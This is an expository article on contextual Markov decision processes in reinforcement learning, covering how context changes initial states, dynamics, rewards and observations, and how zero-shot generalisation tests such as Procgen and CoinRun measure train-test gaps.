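# Context-Dependent Components of a Markov Decision Process and Their Role in Generalisation Tests

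## Contextual Markov decision processes and zero-shot tests

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. For a long time, researchers tested most agents in the same environment they had trained them in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with supervised learning, where the test data are normally separate from the training data. They point to agents that do badly when their environment changes slightly, sometimes even when only the random seed changes.

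A contextual Markov decision process (CMDP) is the usual mathematical model for a stricter kind of test. It describes a family of related environments and a variable, the context, whose value selects one of them for each episode (a single run from start to finish). The context can determine where the agent starts, how the environment responds to actions, which outcomes earn reward, and what the agent observes. A robot that walks equally well from any corner of a room may still fall over on ice, so a low score in a new environment is hard to interpret without knowing which of these components changed.

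### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential decisions using a set of states, a set of actions and three functions. The initial state distribution ρ(s) gives the probability that an episode starts in state s. The dynamics P(s'|s,a) give the probability of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. The reward function R(s,a) gives the numerical reward the agent receives for taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

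A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The environment and the policy may both be random, so the goal of learning is to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

The running example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 2 and can move left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. Reaching cell 4 earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going right twice gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while going left twice gives 0. An agent that steps left once before heading right needs four moves and gets 0.9³ = 0.729. The best policy is to go right in every cell.

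This agent observes which cell it is in. A robot with a camera only gets a picture, and two different states can produce the same picture. A partially observable MDP models this by adding an observation function φ(o|s), which produces the observation o from the state s. In an ordinary MDP, the best policy that uses only the current state does at least as well as any policy that also remembers the past. Under partial observability, memory can help, because earlier observations may distinguish two states that look the same now. A policy with memory takes the history of observations, actions and rewards as its input, often through a recurrent neural network.

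### Adding a context that stays fixed

Kirk and colleagues define a CMDP as a partially observable MDP whose full state is a pair (s, c), where s is the underlying state, which changes within an episode, and c is the context. At the start of each episode, the environment draws c from a distribution p(c) and then draws the first underlying state from ρ(s|c), so the probability of a starting pair is p(c)ρ(s|c). *NASimJax* (2026), which presents a framework for training agents in simulated penetration tests of computer networks, gives this product explicitly. The episode then runs as usual, except that every function also takes c as an argument.

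This is a CMDP because c stays the same until the episode ends, so the probability of moving from (s, c) to (s', c') is zero whenever c' differs from c. Fixing c across all episodes leaves an ordinary decision process, with or without partial observability. In Procgen, a benchmark of arcade games with computer-generated levels, each game is one CMDP whose context is the level generator's seed. Fixing the seed leaves a single level. Kirk and colleagues do not treat a seed as context if it drives random events during play. They count those events as ordinary randomness in the dynamics, because nobody could control them outside a simulator.

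*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) separates variables that stay fixed from the rest of the state. Its example is blood sugar in diabetes patients, which depends heavily on age and gender. A patient's age group does not change during one series of measurements, so including it in the state produces several chains of states with no transitions between them. A separate transition table for each context is more compact. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes context from state by timescale. For example, a robot's joint angles change after every action, while the friction of the floor stays the same for a long time.

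The line between context and state is not always sharp, and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, thinks the field has drawn it too rigidly. He would count as context both the new friction a robot meets when it steps from a paved path onto grass mid-episode and the battery charge that its own actions run down. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) mentions special cases in which the environment draws a new context at every step. Under the fixed-context rule, the model can still include such changing features, but as part of the underlying state, where the dynamics can alter them. Each episode then has only one context, which makes comparisons cleaner.

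"Context" also has another meaning, which can mislead readers. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), it means what the agent observes at each step, rather than something fixed.

### The four components a context can alter

Xu and colleagues list four parts of the model that may depend on the context. A self-driving car, one of the examples in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, can illustrate all four.

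- The initial state distribution, ρ(s|c), is the probability of starting an episode in each underlying state, given the context. A car that works in another town begins its trips on other streets.
- The dynamics, P(s'|s,a,c), give the probability of each next state, given the state, action and context. On a wet road the same pressure on the brake stops the car later.
- The reward function, R(s,a,c), is the number that scores an action in a state, given the context. With a different passenger aboard, a different address counts as success.
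- The observation function, φ(o|s,c), is the rule that produces what the agent sees. At dusk the same junction, with the same cars in it, gives a darker image.

The set of actions is the same in every context. In the corridor, a context could change the starting cell, whether a step slips or goes the wrong way, which end has the reward, or the picture the agent receives of the cells.

A change of context often alters several components at once. When engineers train a robot in simulation and then deploy it, Kirk and colleagues expect the dynamics, the observations and the distribution of states to change, but probably not the reward. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 vary the initial states, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. They attribute this imbalance mostly to engineering effort, since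 shuffling or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Xu and colleagues classified methods papers instead of environments and found that the dynamics were the most popular component, perhaps because so much of that work aims to transfer robot policies from simulation to the real world.

### How the definition grew, and why definitions still differ

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) presents an early model in which the context alters only the dynamics. Its examples include an agent that swings bats of different weights, handles cups with different amounts of liquid, or drives unfamiliar cars. A few hidden parameters, such as the length of the bat, determine how the system moves, and they stay fixed for the whole of a task. The reward function is the same for every task, on the grounds that the agent always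 wants to swing the bat. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris noted that this is an easy kind of partial observability, because the hidden parameters don't change during a task and, once they are known, the task is an ordinary MDP.

Hallak and colleagues introduced the name CMDP two years later. They defined it as a function from contexts to MDPs that share their states and actions, but whose transitions, rewards and initial state distribution all depend on c. In their analysis, they assumed for simplicity that rewards and initial states do not depend on the context. They concentrated on hidden contexts, such as the age or gender of a website's visitor, which the site has to guess from the pages visited. The paper did not contain a generalisation test in the present sense, because their learner keeps learning from one episode to the next and they scored it by the reward it loses against an agent that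 knows the right context from the start.

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) moved the context inside the state, as a constant part alongside a part that varies. A CMDP can then be rewritten so that only its initial states vary. They also supplied the test, which is to train on a sample of contexts and then measure the return over all of them. Kirk and colleagues built on that version by making the observation function depend on the context, leaving open whether the agent observes the context, and allowing the test contexts to follow a different distribution from the training contexts. Xu and colleagues published their explicit list of four in 2022.

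Not all later papers use the broad definition. In *Contextualize Me*, which comes with the CARL benchmark library, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) leave the observation function out of the context-dependent components. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) and *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) leave out both the observation function and the initial states. In *When to ASK* (2026), the context affects only the observation function. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) use the full definition in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, where they train agents to race unfamiliar cars.

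| Components that depend on the context | Definition in |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | Doshi-Velez and Konidaris |
| Dynamics, reward | Beukman and colleagues; *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*; *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* |
| Dynamics, reward, initial states | Hallak and colleagues; Benjamins and colleagues; Biedenkapp |
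| Observations | *When to ASK* |
| Dynamics, reward, initial states, observations | Kirk and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Grooten and colleagues; *NASimJax* |

Even a correct reading of a paper's CMDP definition can give the wrong idea of what the paper tested, so the experiments are a better guide. Beukman and colleagues include a context-dependent reward in their CMDP but hold the reward fixed, because their subject is dynamics. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* does the same. In CARL, nearly all of the 145 adjustable features affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward, although the definition treats the two equally.

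### Observed contexts, hidden contexts and memory

A context is observed if the agent's input includes it, and hidden if the agent must infer it or act without it. Many contexts are partly observed, as when the self-driving car knows its destination but cannot directly measure the road's grip. An observed context is not always useful, since, as Benjamins and colleagues point out, a random seed identifies a level without describing anything in it.

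A policy that cannot observe the context can lose reward. Biedenkapp gives a toy case in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally likely, a policy with neither the context nor a memory earns one half per step on average, whatever it does. A policy that receives the context can earn 1 at every step. Benjamins and colleagues sketch a proof that, in general, no single policy is guaranteed to be optimal in every context unless it takes the context as an input. A policy without the context loses reward only if two contexts share a reachable state but require different actions in it.

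Their argument concerns policies without memory. In the toy case, an agent that remembers its first action and the resulting reward can work out the context and choose correctly from the second step on, losing at most one reward. This works only if the history contains evidence that identifies the context. The agents of Grooten and colleagues remember recent observations and actions, which can reveal a heavy car or a weak engine. That record would not reveal a hidden change in the reward function alone, unless the observation happened to show it.

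Their racing experiment suggests that observing the context does not always make generalisation easier. In the simulator Gran Turismo 7, they ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their physical features are, trained on the most ordinary 80% and tested on the rest. One policy, the oracle, received the car's features in both training and testing. Their own method, SPARC, used the features during training but relied on its recent history at test time. On the ordinary cars, the oracle was faster on all three tracks. On the unusual cars, the oracle completed a lap with 91% of them on the Grand Valley track and 85% on a rallycross track, compared with 98% and 100% for SPARC. The two were about level on the third track, the Nürburgring. These results are averages over only three training runs each. The oracle may have learned to rely on feature values that, for unusual cars, fell outside those it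 had seen in training.

An agent can also lack information about a context it sees in full. Ghosh and colleagues built a task in which the context is a picture of a piece of clothing and the agent must guess its label. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1 and the agent tries again, while a right guess ends the episode. Since the picture determines the label, nothing is hidden, and an optimal policy for the MDP gives one fixed answer per picture. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned such a policy, and on new pictures it kept repeating the same wrong answer. A variant that ruled out failed guesses was no better on the training pictures but did much better on new ones. With few training contexts, the agent is uncertain about what a new context implies, and in a test this uncertainty works like partial observability.

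### Training contexts, test contexts and the gap

To turn a CMDP into a test, one chooses a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. Restricting the CMDP to either set means discarding the other contexts and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If ten contexts are equally likely and four are used for training, each of the four gets probability ¼.

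Kirk and colleagues call the resulting problem zero-shot policy transfer. The learning algorithm may interact with the training contexts for a limited number of steps or episodes, and must then deliver a policy. Its score is the expected test return,

J(π, C_test) = the sum, over all c in C_test, of p_test(c) × V(π, c),

where V(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c and p_test(c) is the rescaled probability. "Zero-shot" means that no further training takes place in the test contexts. The policy may have a memory, so it can adapt within one episode, as the racing agents do. It may not carry anything over to the next, which rules out methods that need several practice episodes in each new environment.

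The standard Procgen protocol trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and tests on the full distribution of levels. Grooten and colleagues instead kept their training and test sets strictly apart. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* uses two test sets, one with contexts inside the range of the training contexts (interpolation) and one with contexts outside it (extrapolation). Some researchers let the algorithm choose how often to train on each context, which changes p(c) during training but adds no contexts to the training set.

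*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "zero-shot" in a narrower sense, for a family of MDPs that share their dynamics and initial states and differ only in the reward function, which is one of the four components.

The generalisation gap is the average return in the training contexts minus the average return in the test contexts:

gap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test).

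A policy with an average return of 0.9 in its training corridors and 0.5 in the test corridors has a gap of 0.4. A gap can appear even when both sets of corridors come from the same distribution. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a policy trained in only a few environments typically fits them too closely. Researchers usually report the gap next to the test return, because a policy that acts at random also has a gap of about zero.

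Benjamins and colleagues propose a different measure, the optimality gap, which is the best achievable return in each context minus the policy's return there, averaged over contexts. They estimated it for CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, with 64 different pole lengths. They trained one general agent on all 64 lengths without telling it the length, and a separate specialist on each. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and finished around 40% fewer episodes. Both kinds of agent were tested on pole lengths they had trained on, where the generalisation gap is zero by definition.

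## Contexts that change the initial state distribution

Suppose the context changes only ρ(s|c). The agent starts somewhere else, but the dynamics, the reward function and the observation function are the same in every context. The expected return of a policy π in context c is then a weighted average,

V(π, c) = the sum, over all states s, of ρ(s|c) × V(π, s),

where V(π, s) is the expected return of π from state s. The context affects only the weights. A policy that earns the best possible return from every state therefore earns the best possible return in every context, and an agent that sees its state does not need to know the context as well.

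Training rarely produces such a policy, because an agent can get the maximum training return without acting well in every state. In the corridor, an agent that always starts in cell 2 and has learned to go right visits only cells 2, 3 and 4. Its training return of 0.9 would be the same whatever it did in cell 1. If a test starts it in cell 1, its return depends on an action it may never have learned. Going right three times gives a return of 0.9² = 0.81, while a single step left ends the episode with a return of 0.

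If the agent goes left, the generalisation gap is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. If it goes right, it has made no mistake, but the gap is still 0.09 because cell 1 is one step further from the reward. Starting in cell 3 gives a return of 1 and a gap of −0.1. The generalisation gap therefore partly reflects how hard the starting states are, and the optimality gap takes this into account. The difference in difficulty can be considerable in larger problems. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that new starting states may require an agent to reason over many more states, or much further ahead, than it did in training.

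The corridor agent probably visited cell 1 early in training. Many algorithms explore by taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action currently estimated to be best, and they lower ε as training proceeds. Half the episodes begin with a step left at ε = 1, but only one in 200 does for a trained agent at ε = 0.01. The agent therefore learns about cell 1 mostly in early training, and a neural network may lose what it learned when it later trains almost entirely on other cells.

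### Reachable and unreachable test states

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) defines a state as reachable if some sequence of actions in the training environments has a non-zero probability of leading to it. All five cells of the corridor are reachable from cell 2, even though the trained agent visits only three of them. An agent that starts in a reachable state can only move to states that are also reachable, because it could have got to them in training. A policy that is optimal in all reachable states is therefore optimal from every reachable test start.

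An agent could generalise in this way using only a table of the best action for each reachable state, without working out anything about new states. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) question whether "generalisation" is the right word for it.

As an example of an unreachable start, suppose the corridor's walls are grey in training and blue in the test, and the state includes their colour. No action changes the colour, so "cell 2, blue walls" and every state that follows it are unreachable. Learning to act well in grey corridors therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will act well in a blue one. The colour can count as part of the starting state because the agent sees it from the first step. For the same reason, Weltevrede and colleagues treat different door positions and goals as different starting states in their experiments. They set aside cases where an unreachable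 start leads back to familiar states, which can sometimes happen, for example through a one-way door.

Unreachable test states can come from the same distribution as the training states. For example, if one generator produces both the training and the test levels, and the agent trains on only a few of them, most of the others will be unreachable.

A reachable state can also be very hard to find. With three actions to choose from, an agent that acts at random has about a one in 3.5 billion chance of carrying out a particular sequence of 20. The outcome of training depends on the states the agent visits, which may not include every state that meets the definition of reachable.

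### Reachable starts and diverse replay

If the agent can reach the test's starting states during training, exploration gives it direct practice in the states it will face. In ordinary training on a single task, it makes sense to stop exploring once the agent has found the best route, since it will never need the other states. When a test uses new starting states, the agent has to act well in some of those other states too.

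Weltevrede and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained it from 40 starting states, which differed in the agent's position and direction and in the locations of the goal and doorways. They used deep Q-learning (DQN), which trains a neural network on a replay buffer, a store of past moves, to estimate the return that follows each action. In runs of 500,000 steps, they lowered the exploration rate ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 steps, or over the whole run. The buffer was large enough to keep every move, so a longer exploration schedule left more varied data in it.

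The two test sets had 40 starts each. In the reachable set, only the agent's position and direction differed from training. The unreachable set used the same positions, directions and goals but had doorway arrangements the agent had never encountered. Averaged over 100 runs per schedule, more exploration barely changed the training return, but it increased the share of reachable states in which the policy was optimal and raised the return on the reachable test. The reachable set comes close to changing only ρ, so this is good evidence about new starting positions, although it comes from just one very small environment.

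A second experiment showed that how often the agent trains on the varied data also matters. In runs of a million steps, the ordinary agent's test return began to fall after 500,000 steps, when exploration had almost stopped and the buffer was filling with repetitions of the same routes. Another agent drew its training examples evenly from the distinct state-action pairs in the buffer. Its test return kept rising, and it finished ahead of the ordinary agent on every measure except training return.

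*Prepare Before You Act* (2025) trains a policy to rearrange an unexpected starting scene into one of a few familiar "anchor" states before the main task begins, so the agent avoids unfamiliar states instead of practising in them. The paper derives an approximate upper bound on the generalisation gap that grows with the variance of the states, so gathering the starts around a few anchors lowers the bound. In the corridor, the agent would first walk to cell 2 and then do what it learned there. The approach only works if the agent can reach an anchor from the new start, so it would not help with blue walls.

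### Unreachable starts and misleading correlations

More exploration also raised the return on the test with unreachable states in the four-room experiments. Practice in those states cannot directly explain the gain, because the agent could not have visited any of them during training.

Weltevrede and colleagues use a cross-shaped gridworld to explain why visiting more states during training can help an agent generalise. The goal is at the centre, and extra moves connect the ends of neighbouring arms. Each of the four training contexts has its own starting position and background colour. An agent that always takes the best route sees each colour only along one arm, where a single action is always correct, so it can get a perfect training return by learning which action goes with which colour. This rule doesn't help when the background colour is new. If the agent wanders around the whole cross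 in every context, it sees each colour together with each correct action, so the colour no longer predicts which action is correct. The extra states work like data augmentation in image recognition, where adding altered copies of training pictures teaches a network to ignore irrelevant features.

The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a phase in which the agent explores and ignores the reward. The length of this phase is a random number between 0 and a maximum K, and the state the agent ends up in becomes the start of the episode proper. The main policy trains only on what happens afterwards. In the corridor, some episodes would begin in cell 1 or cell 3, even though the environment always puts the agent in cell 2. The test has no exploration phase.

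The experiment on the cross used random moves with K = 8 and compared Explore-Go with plain PPO, a standard algorithm that learns mainly from the current policy's recent behaviour, over 100 runs per method. Plain PPO learned the four training contexts almost perfectly but did not reliably solve the task on a new background. PPO with Explore-Go learned more slowly, reached a similar training return and did significantly better in the test.

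The same idea had mixed results on Procgen, where K was 200 and a separately trained agent did the exploring. Over five runs per game, Explore-Go seemed to improve the test return in three games (Bigfish, Plunder and Starpilot) and to lower it slightly in two (Chaser and Ninja), with no significant difference in the other eleven. In the three games where it seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so the state changes a lot even if the player hardly moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent was not very good at finding new states. The main policy also trains on less data, because it doesn't learn from the exploration steps, which count towards the total.

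More exploration does not help when the test requires something that no training state could teach. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) considers scenes containing combinations of objects that never occur in training. Neither more exploration nor more training data will produce such a scene, and a network's estimates of its value are unreliable. The paper concludes that the policy itself has to generalise better. This is compatible with the results on the cross, where exploration did not show the agent any new colours but did remove a reason to rely on the old ones.

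### Exploring more and learning accurate values

Exploration can also lead the agent to learn wrong values. DQN updates its value for an action towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times its own estimate of the next state's value. For a step right from cell 1, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is correct because the agent's estimate for cell 2 is accurate. Suppose the corridor had another cell to the left of cell 1, with a best return of 0.729. If the agent has hardly visited cell 1 and estimates its value at 0.3, the target for a step right from the new cell is only 0.27. Such errors can spread through all the states the agent visits only while exploring.

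*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in a four-room environment with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts, using 20 runs per method. Adding a small share of random moves to the replay buffer left the training return almost unchanged and improved the test return slightly, but made the value estimates less accurate. Explore-Go avoids much of this inaccuracy because, after exploring, the agent follows its own policy from the new state and learns from the result. Explore-Go improved the test return with both DQN and PPO.

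Weltevrede and colleagues also compared Explore-Go with a method that keeps exploring throughout training, using parallel copies of the agent that explore to different degrees. Those agents tried a larger share of the possible state-action pairs than the Explore-Go agents but learned less accurate values and did worse in the test. Making an ordinary DQN agent explore more had a similar result. These results suggest that accuracy matters as well as coverage, although the researchers say their experiments do not fully separate the two.

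Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze from the game-based platform ViZDoom, where the agent sees only what is in front of it and the context sets the goal and the agent's starting position and direction. Explore-Go significantly increased the test return, while training returns were similar with and without it. Most of these tasks consist of reaching a particular place or position, so it is unclear how well the method would work on other kinds of task.

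### How many levels does an agent need?

The experiments above vary how widely an agent explores its training contexts, while an older line of work varies the number of contexts. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a platform game whose character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. The coin's fixed position became important when later researchers moved it. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with more levels spent less time on each.

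They repeated the experiment with RandomMazes, in which the agent has to find the goal in a maze of up to 25 by 25 cells while seeing only a 9 by 9 patch around itself. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five training runs for CoinRun and three for the mazes. For each number of CoinRun training levels, they trained two kinds of network. The figures are for the better kind, which had a memory added for the mazes.

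| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, test | RandomMazes, training | RandomMazes, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

After training on 100 levels, the CoinRun agent solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of new levels. The gap almost disappeared with 16,000 training levels, but in the mazes it was still about 12 percentage points. The number of training levels needed also depends on the network. A smaller network solved only 87.6% of new CoinRun levels after training on 16,000.

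When Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on 500 levels and replaced some of its actions with random ones, its performance on new levels improved more than with any of four standard remedies for overfitting, including data augmentation. This fits the argument that visiting more states helps, but overriding the agent's actions also makes the environment less predictable, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. They also cite earlier maze experiments in which agents often memorised their training levels despite random starting positions.

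### Procgen's protocol

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, to test whether such results held more widely. CoinRun became the first of these games. In every game, the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image and chooses among 15 actions. The standard protocol of 200 levels and 25 million steps applies to the easy setting. In the hard setting, the agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps and then takes the same kind of test.

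The training sets are small partly because training takes a long time. One run on the hard setting took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about three on the easy setting. In a larger experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to the small sets in almost every game. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. They chose 500 levels for the hard setting because generalisation starts to appear at around that number. In some games the gap was small only because the agent also did badly on the training levels.

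Past a certain point, adding levels also improved the training return in many games, whereas in supervised learning more training data usually makes the training set harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as a curriculum. An agent that learns something general on an easy level can use it on a harder one.

They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where success led to the next level and failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became good at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

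Researchers still use the 200-level protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 of each game and tests on levels 200 and above, so no training level appears in the test.

*Stack more levels* (2026) reports a newer experiment with many more levels. It trained PPO agents with three playing styles on Super Mario levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones. The "runner" won 9.1% of the new levels after training on 100 levels, 46.2% after 1,000, 63.0% after 10,000 and 64.8% after 50,000. The "collector" rose from 20.2% with 100 levels to 85.5% with 50,000. The "killer", which seeks out enemies, reached 82.3% with 10,000 levels but dropped to 68.0% with 50,000. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so those with 50,000 levels saw each one less often, and the paper suggests that fighting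 enemies may take more practice than running or collecting. More levels generally helped, but the three styles did not all stop improving at the same number.

### What else changes from level to level

None of these level-count results measures a change in ρ alone. A Procgen seed sets the layout and object positions, but also the graphics and backgrounds, so an agent may fail on a new level because of its unfamiliar appearance rather than its layout. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) lists layout, visual appearance and starting positions among the things that vary, and *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the dynamics.

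The descriptions of individual games support the longer list. In Bossfight, the seed sets how much damage the boss can take. In Plunder, it determines which ships are enemies and which are friendly, so firing at the same ship can earn a reward in one level and a penalty in another. A picture in the corner of the screen shows which ships to hit. Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks built entirely from seeds because such benchmarks limit how precise an experiment can be. RandomMazes has much simpler graphics, but its walls still differ from maze to maze, so it tests agents on new layouts and not just on new positions in a familiar layout.

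*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to isolating ρ in BabyAI, a gridworld where the agent follows written instructions such as "pick up a key". For each environment seed, 100 runs of a pretrained policy identify rooms the agent can reach. The test then places a further-trained version of the policy at ten random positions in each of those rooms and records how often it succeeds at the first attempt. A new position often requires a very different route than the original one did. With only 100 runs, the test may omit reachable rooms that the pretrained policy seldom enters.

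## Contexts that change the observations

When the context changes only the observation function φ(o|s,c), the starting states, dynamics and reward function stay the same, but the agent sees each state differently, with new colours, another background, dimmer lighting or a different camera angle. The blue corridor in the previous section is an example if the wall colour counts as part of the observation rather than the starting state. The best action in each state does not depend on the context, so the agent has to respond the same way to different observations of the same state.

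For agents without memory, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, prove that such a change is equivalent to a change of policy. In context c, the probability that the agent takes action a in state s is

π_c(a|s) = the sum, over all observations o, of φ(o|s,c) × π(a|o).

The expected return in context c equals the return of this induced state policy in the underlying MDP, which all contexts share. The generalisation gap is therefore the difference in return between two policies in the same MDP. For example, a corridor agent might go right when the walls are grey and move at random when they are blue. Going right earns a return of 0.9, and moving at random earns about 0.38 on average. The gap of about 0.52 is due entirely to the agent's reaction to the colour.

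### Observational overfitting

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with reward for moving forward, and tested them on 11 new ones. Maps of the pixels that most affected the agent's decisions highlighted the timer, the clouds and the background textures. These all change as the character advances, so in a familiar level they indicate how far the character has got. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

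Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40. They call the problem observational overfitting, meaning reliance on features of the observations that correlate with progress in training but are irrelevant to the task.

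To study it separately from other causes of failure, they built a family of environments as follows.

1. Fix one MDP, with its states, actions, dynamics and rewards.
2. Choose a function f that turns the state into the part of the observation that is the same in every context. In a game, this would be the character, monsters and items.
3. For each context θ, randomly draw a function g_θ that turns the state into a second part, such as the background.
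4. Combine the two parts into the observation φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)). In the experiments, h just puts them side by side.
5. Train a policy on a sample of contexts and measure its return on the whole distribution.

The second part, g_θ(s), is irrelevant because the agent never needs it. However, it depends on the state rather than being random noise, so it reliably indicates the state within one context, though the relationship between the two holds only in that context.

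Suppose the state is a number x and the best action is also x. The shared part of the observation always shows x, while the background shows x in training and −x in the test. A policy that gives weight α to the shared part and 1 − α to the background outputs αx + (1 − α)x = x in training, for any α. In the test it outputs αx − (1 − α)x = (2α − 1)x, which is correct only if α = 1. Since every α gives the same training return, maximising that return does not favour α = 1.

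Song and colleagues analysed the same problem in a linear quadratic regulator, a standard control task in which the state changes linearly, the cost is quadratic and the policy is a matrix applied to the observation. By default, the shared part of the observation had 100 numbers and the context-specific part had 1,000. For a one-step version of the task, they proved that ordinary gradient descent cannot remove the policy's weight on the context-specific part, so there must be a generalisation gap. In experiments on the full task, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the size of the context-specific part.

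### Do larger networks overfit more?

Song and colleagues often found that networks with more parameters overfit less. In the linear task, adding extra linear layers to the policy or making its layers wider shrank the generalisation gap, even though neither change lets the policy compute anything new. They attribute this to implicit regularisation, meaning that many policies fit the training contexts and training a larger network tends to find a simpler one. In standard simulated control tasks with ten training contexts, deeper or wider networks often generalised better too, although the effect depended on the task and the type of network. Some deep networks became harder to train.

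In a further experiment, the observations were images, with half of each image generated by f and the other half by g_θ. Song and colleagues compared three networks with 600,000, 622,000 and 823,000 parameters, and the largest generalised best. They then removed the half generated by f. No policy can generalise from the remaining half, because it would have to decode every context's separate encoding at once, so success in training must come from memorisation. When the underlying task was a linear quadratic regulator, the smallest network could memorise 30 contexts but not 50, the middle one could memorise 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorise even 2.

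These networks also differ in design, and Song and colleagues attribute some of the largest one's success to its extra residual blocks, which contain shortcuts around layers. Size alone did not predict the results in CoinRun, where they trained several image-recognition networks on 100 levels. Three networks of the same family, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, all scored 10 in training but 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 in the test. CoinRun levels also differ in layout, so these scores do not measure observational overfitting alone.

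Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, blame over-parameterisation for memorisation in neural networks generally. Experiments by Song and colleagues show that extra parameters need not make this kind of overfitting worse, but not that they always reduce it. To reduce memorisation, Bertoin and Rachelson randomly swap neighbouring positions in the network's last layer of image features during training. They reason that a good action usually remains good when objects move slightly, and that the swaps weaken accidental links between background features and reward. They report better generalisation on Procgen than with other regularisation methods.

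### Three kinds of observation change

An observation change can alter irrelevant details, remove information or change what a signal means. To compare these, suppose the reward is now at the left or right end of the corridor, with equal probability in each episode. Its location is part of the underlying state, and a sign shows green if the reward is on the right and red if it is on the left. An agent that reads the sign and walks to the correct end earns 0.9.

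Painting the walls blue changes only an irrelevant detail. The agent can still see its cell and the sign, so each observation comes from only one state. In *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Mahajan and Zhang (2023) assume that this property, which they call block structure, holds across all contexts. The current observation then determines the state, so a policy without memory can be optimal in every context.

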